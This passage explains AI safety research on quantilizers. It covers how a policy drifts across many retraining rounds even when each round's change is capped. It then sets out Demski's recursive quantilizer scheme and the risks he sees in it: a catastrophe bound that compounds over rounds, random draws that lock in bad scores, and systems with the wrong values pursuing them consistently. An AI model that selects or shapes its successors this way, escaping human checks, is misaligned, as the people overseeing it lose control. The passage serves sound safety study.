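Limiting the change in each round does not solve this. In the bandit with two nearly equal arms, no round moves the policy by more than 0.0001 in chi-squared divergence, so the movements over 230 rounds add up to at most 0.023. Yet after those rounds the policy's divergence from where it started is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will see almost no change. The developer has to compare each model with the original predictor and divide the total allowance across the rounds. Five equal rounds stay within the limit of a single 10% request only if each keeps at least 63% of behaviour.

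Russo points out that repeated retraining could also stall if the model settles on one poor way of acting, because success conditioning never forces it to explore. How often this happens with large trained models is an open question.

### When each generation sets the next one's standard

The score stayed fixed in the retraining calculations, but some proposals let the model revise it. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed one in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where he also listed reasons to doubt it. People supply an initial "safe" distribution over question-answering systems and an initial way to score them. A quantilizer picks new systems, which supply both the distribution and the score for the next round. This repeats until another round would change nothing. The hope is that each generation of systems will interpret human feedback better than the last.

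Demski's first worry is that the bound on risk grows with each round of retraining. If a random draw from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability c, the limit on the risk is c/q after one round, c/q² after two, and so on. With c at one in a million and q at 10%, it reaches 100% after six rounds. Wiser systems might offset this by rejecting dangerous candidates. But at q = 10%, their better judgement would have to remove at least nine tenths of the possible risk after selection in every round to keep the limit from rising. Demski saw no clear argument that it would.

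Randomness is also a problem in the recursive scheme. The quantilizer's random choice protects against a flawed score in a single decision. Over repeated rounds, however, a random draw may produce a poor score, which selects a worse system, which then supplies the score for a later round. If either the score or the distribution is bad enough, nothing later in the process corrects it.

Demski also doubts that a suitable safe distribution exists. Few systems would have the right values, and many others would pursue different values just as consistently. If those others are more common, the probability of catastrophe c exceeds the fraction q that the designer must select to get a system with the right values, so the limit of c/q is above 100%.

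A commenter on the essay suggests two partial remedies. The distribution could contain only small modifications of a system that people already trust, so that catastrophic changes need only be rare near that system. The process could also continue only if each new system improves on the last in several respects, including a much lower chance of catastrophe. The commenter acknowledges that a "small" modification is hard to define, because one changed answer could lead a system to prefer a different score later, and that the previous systems have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, where one bad estimate could itself be catastrophic.
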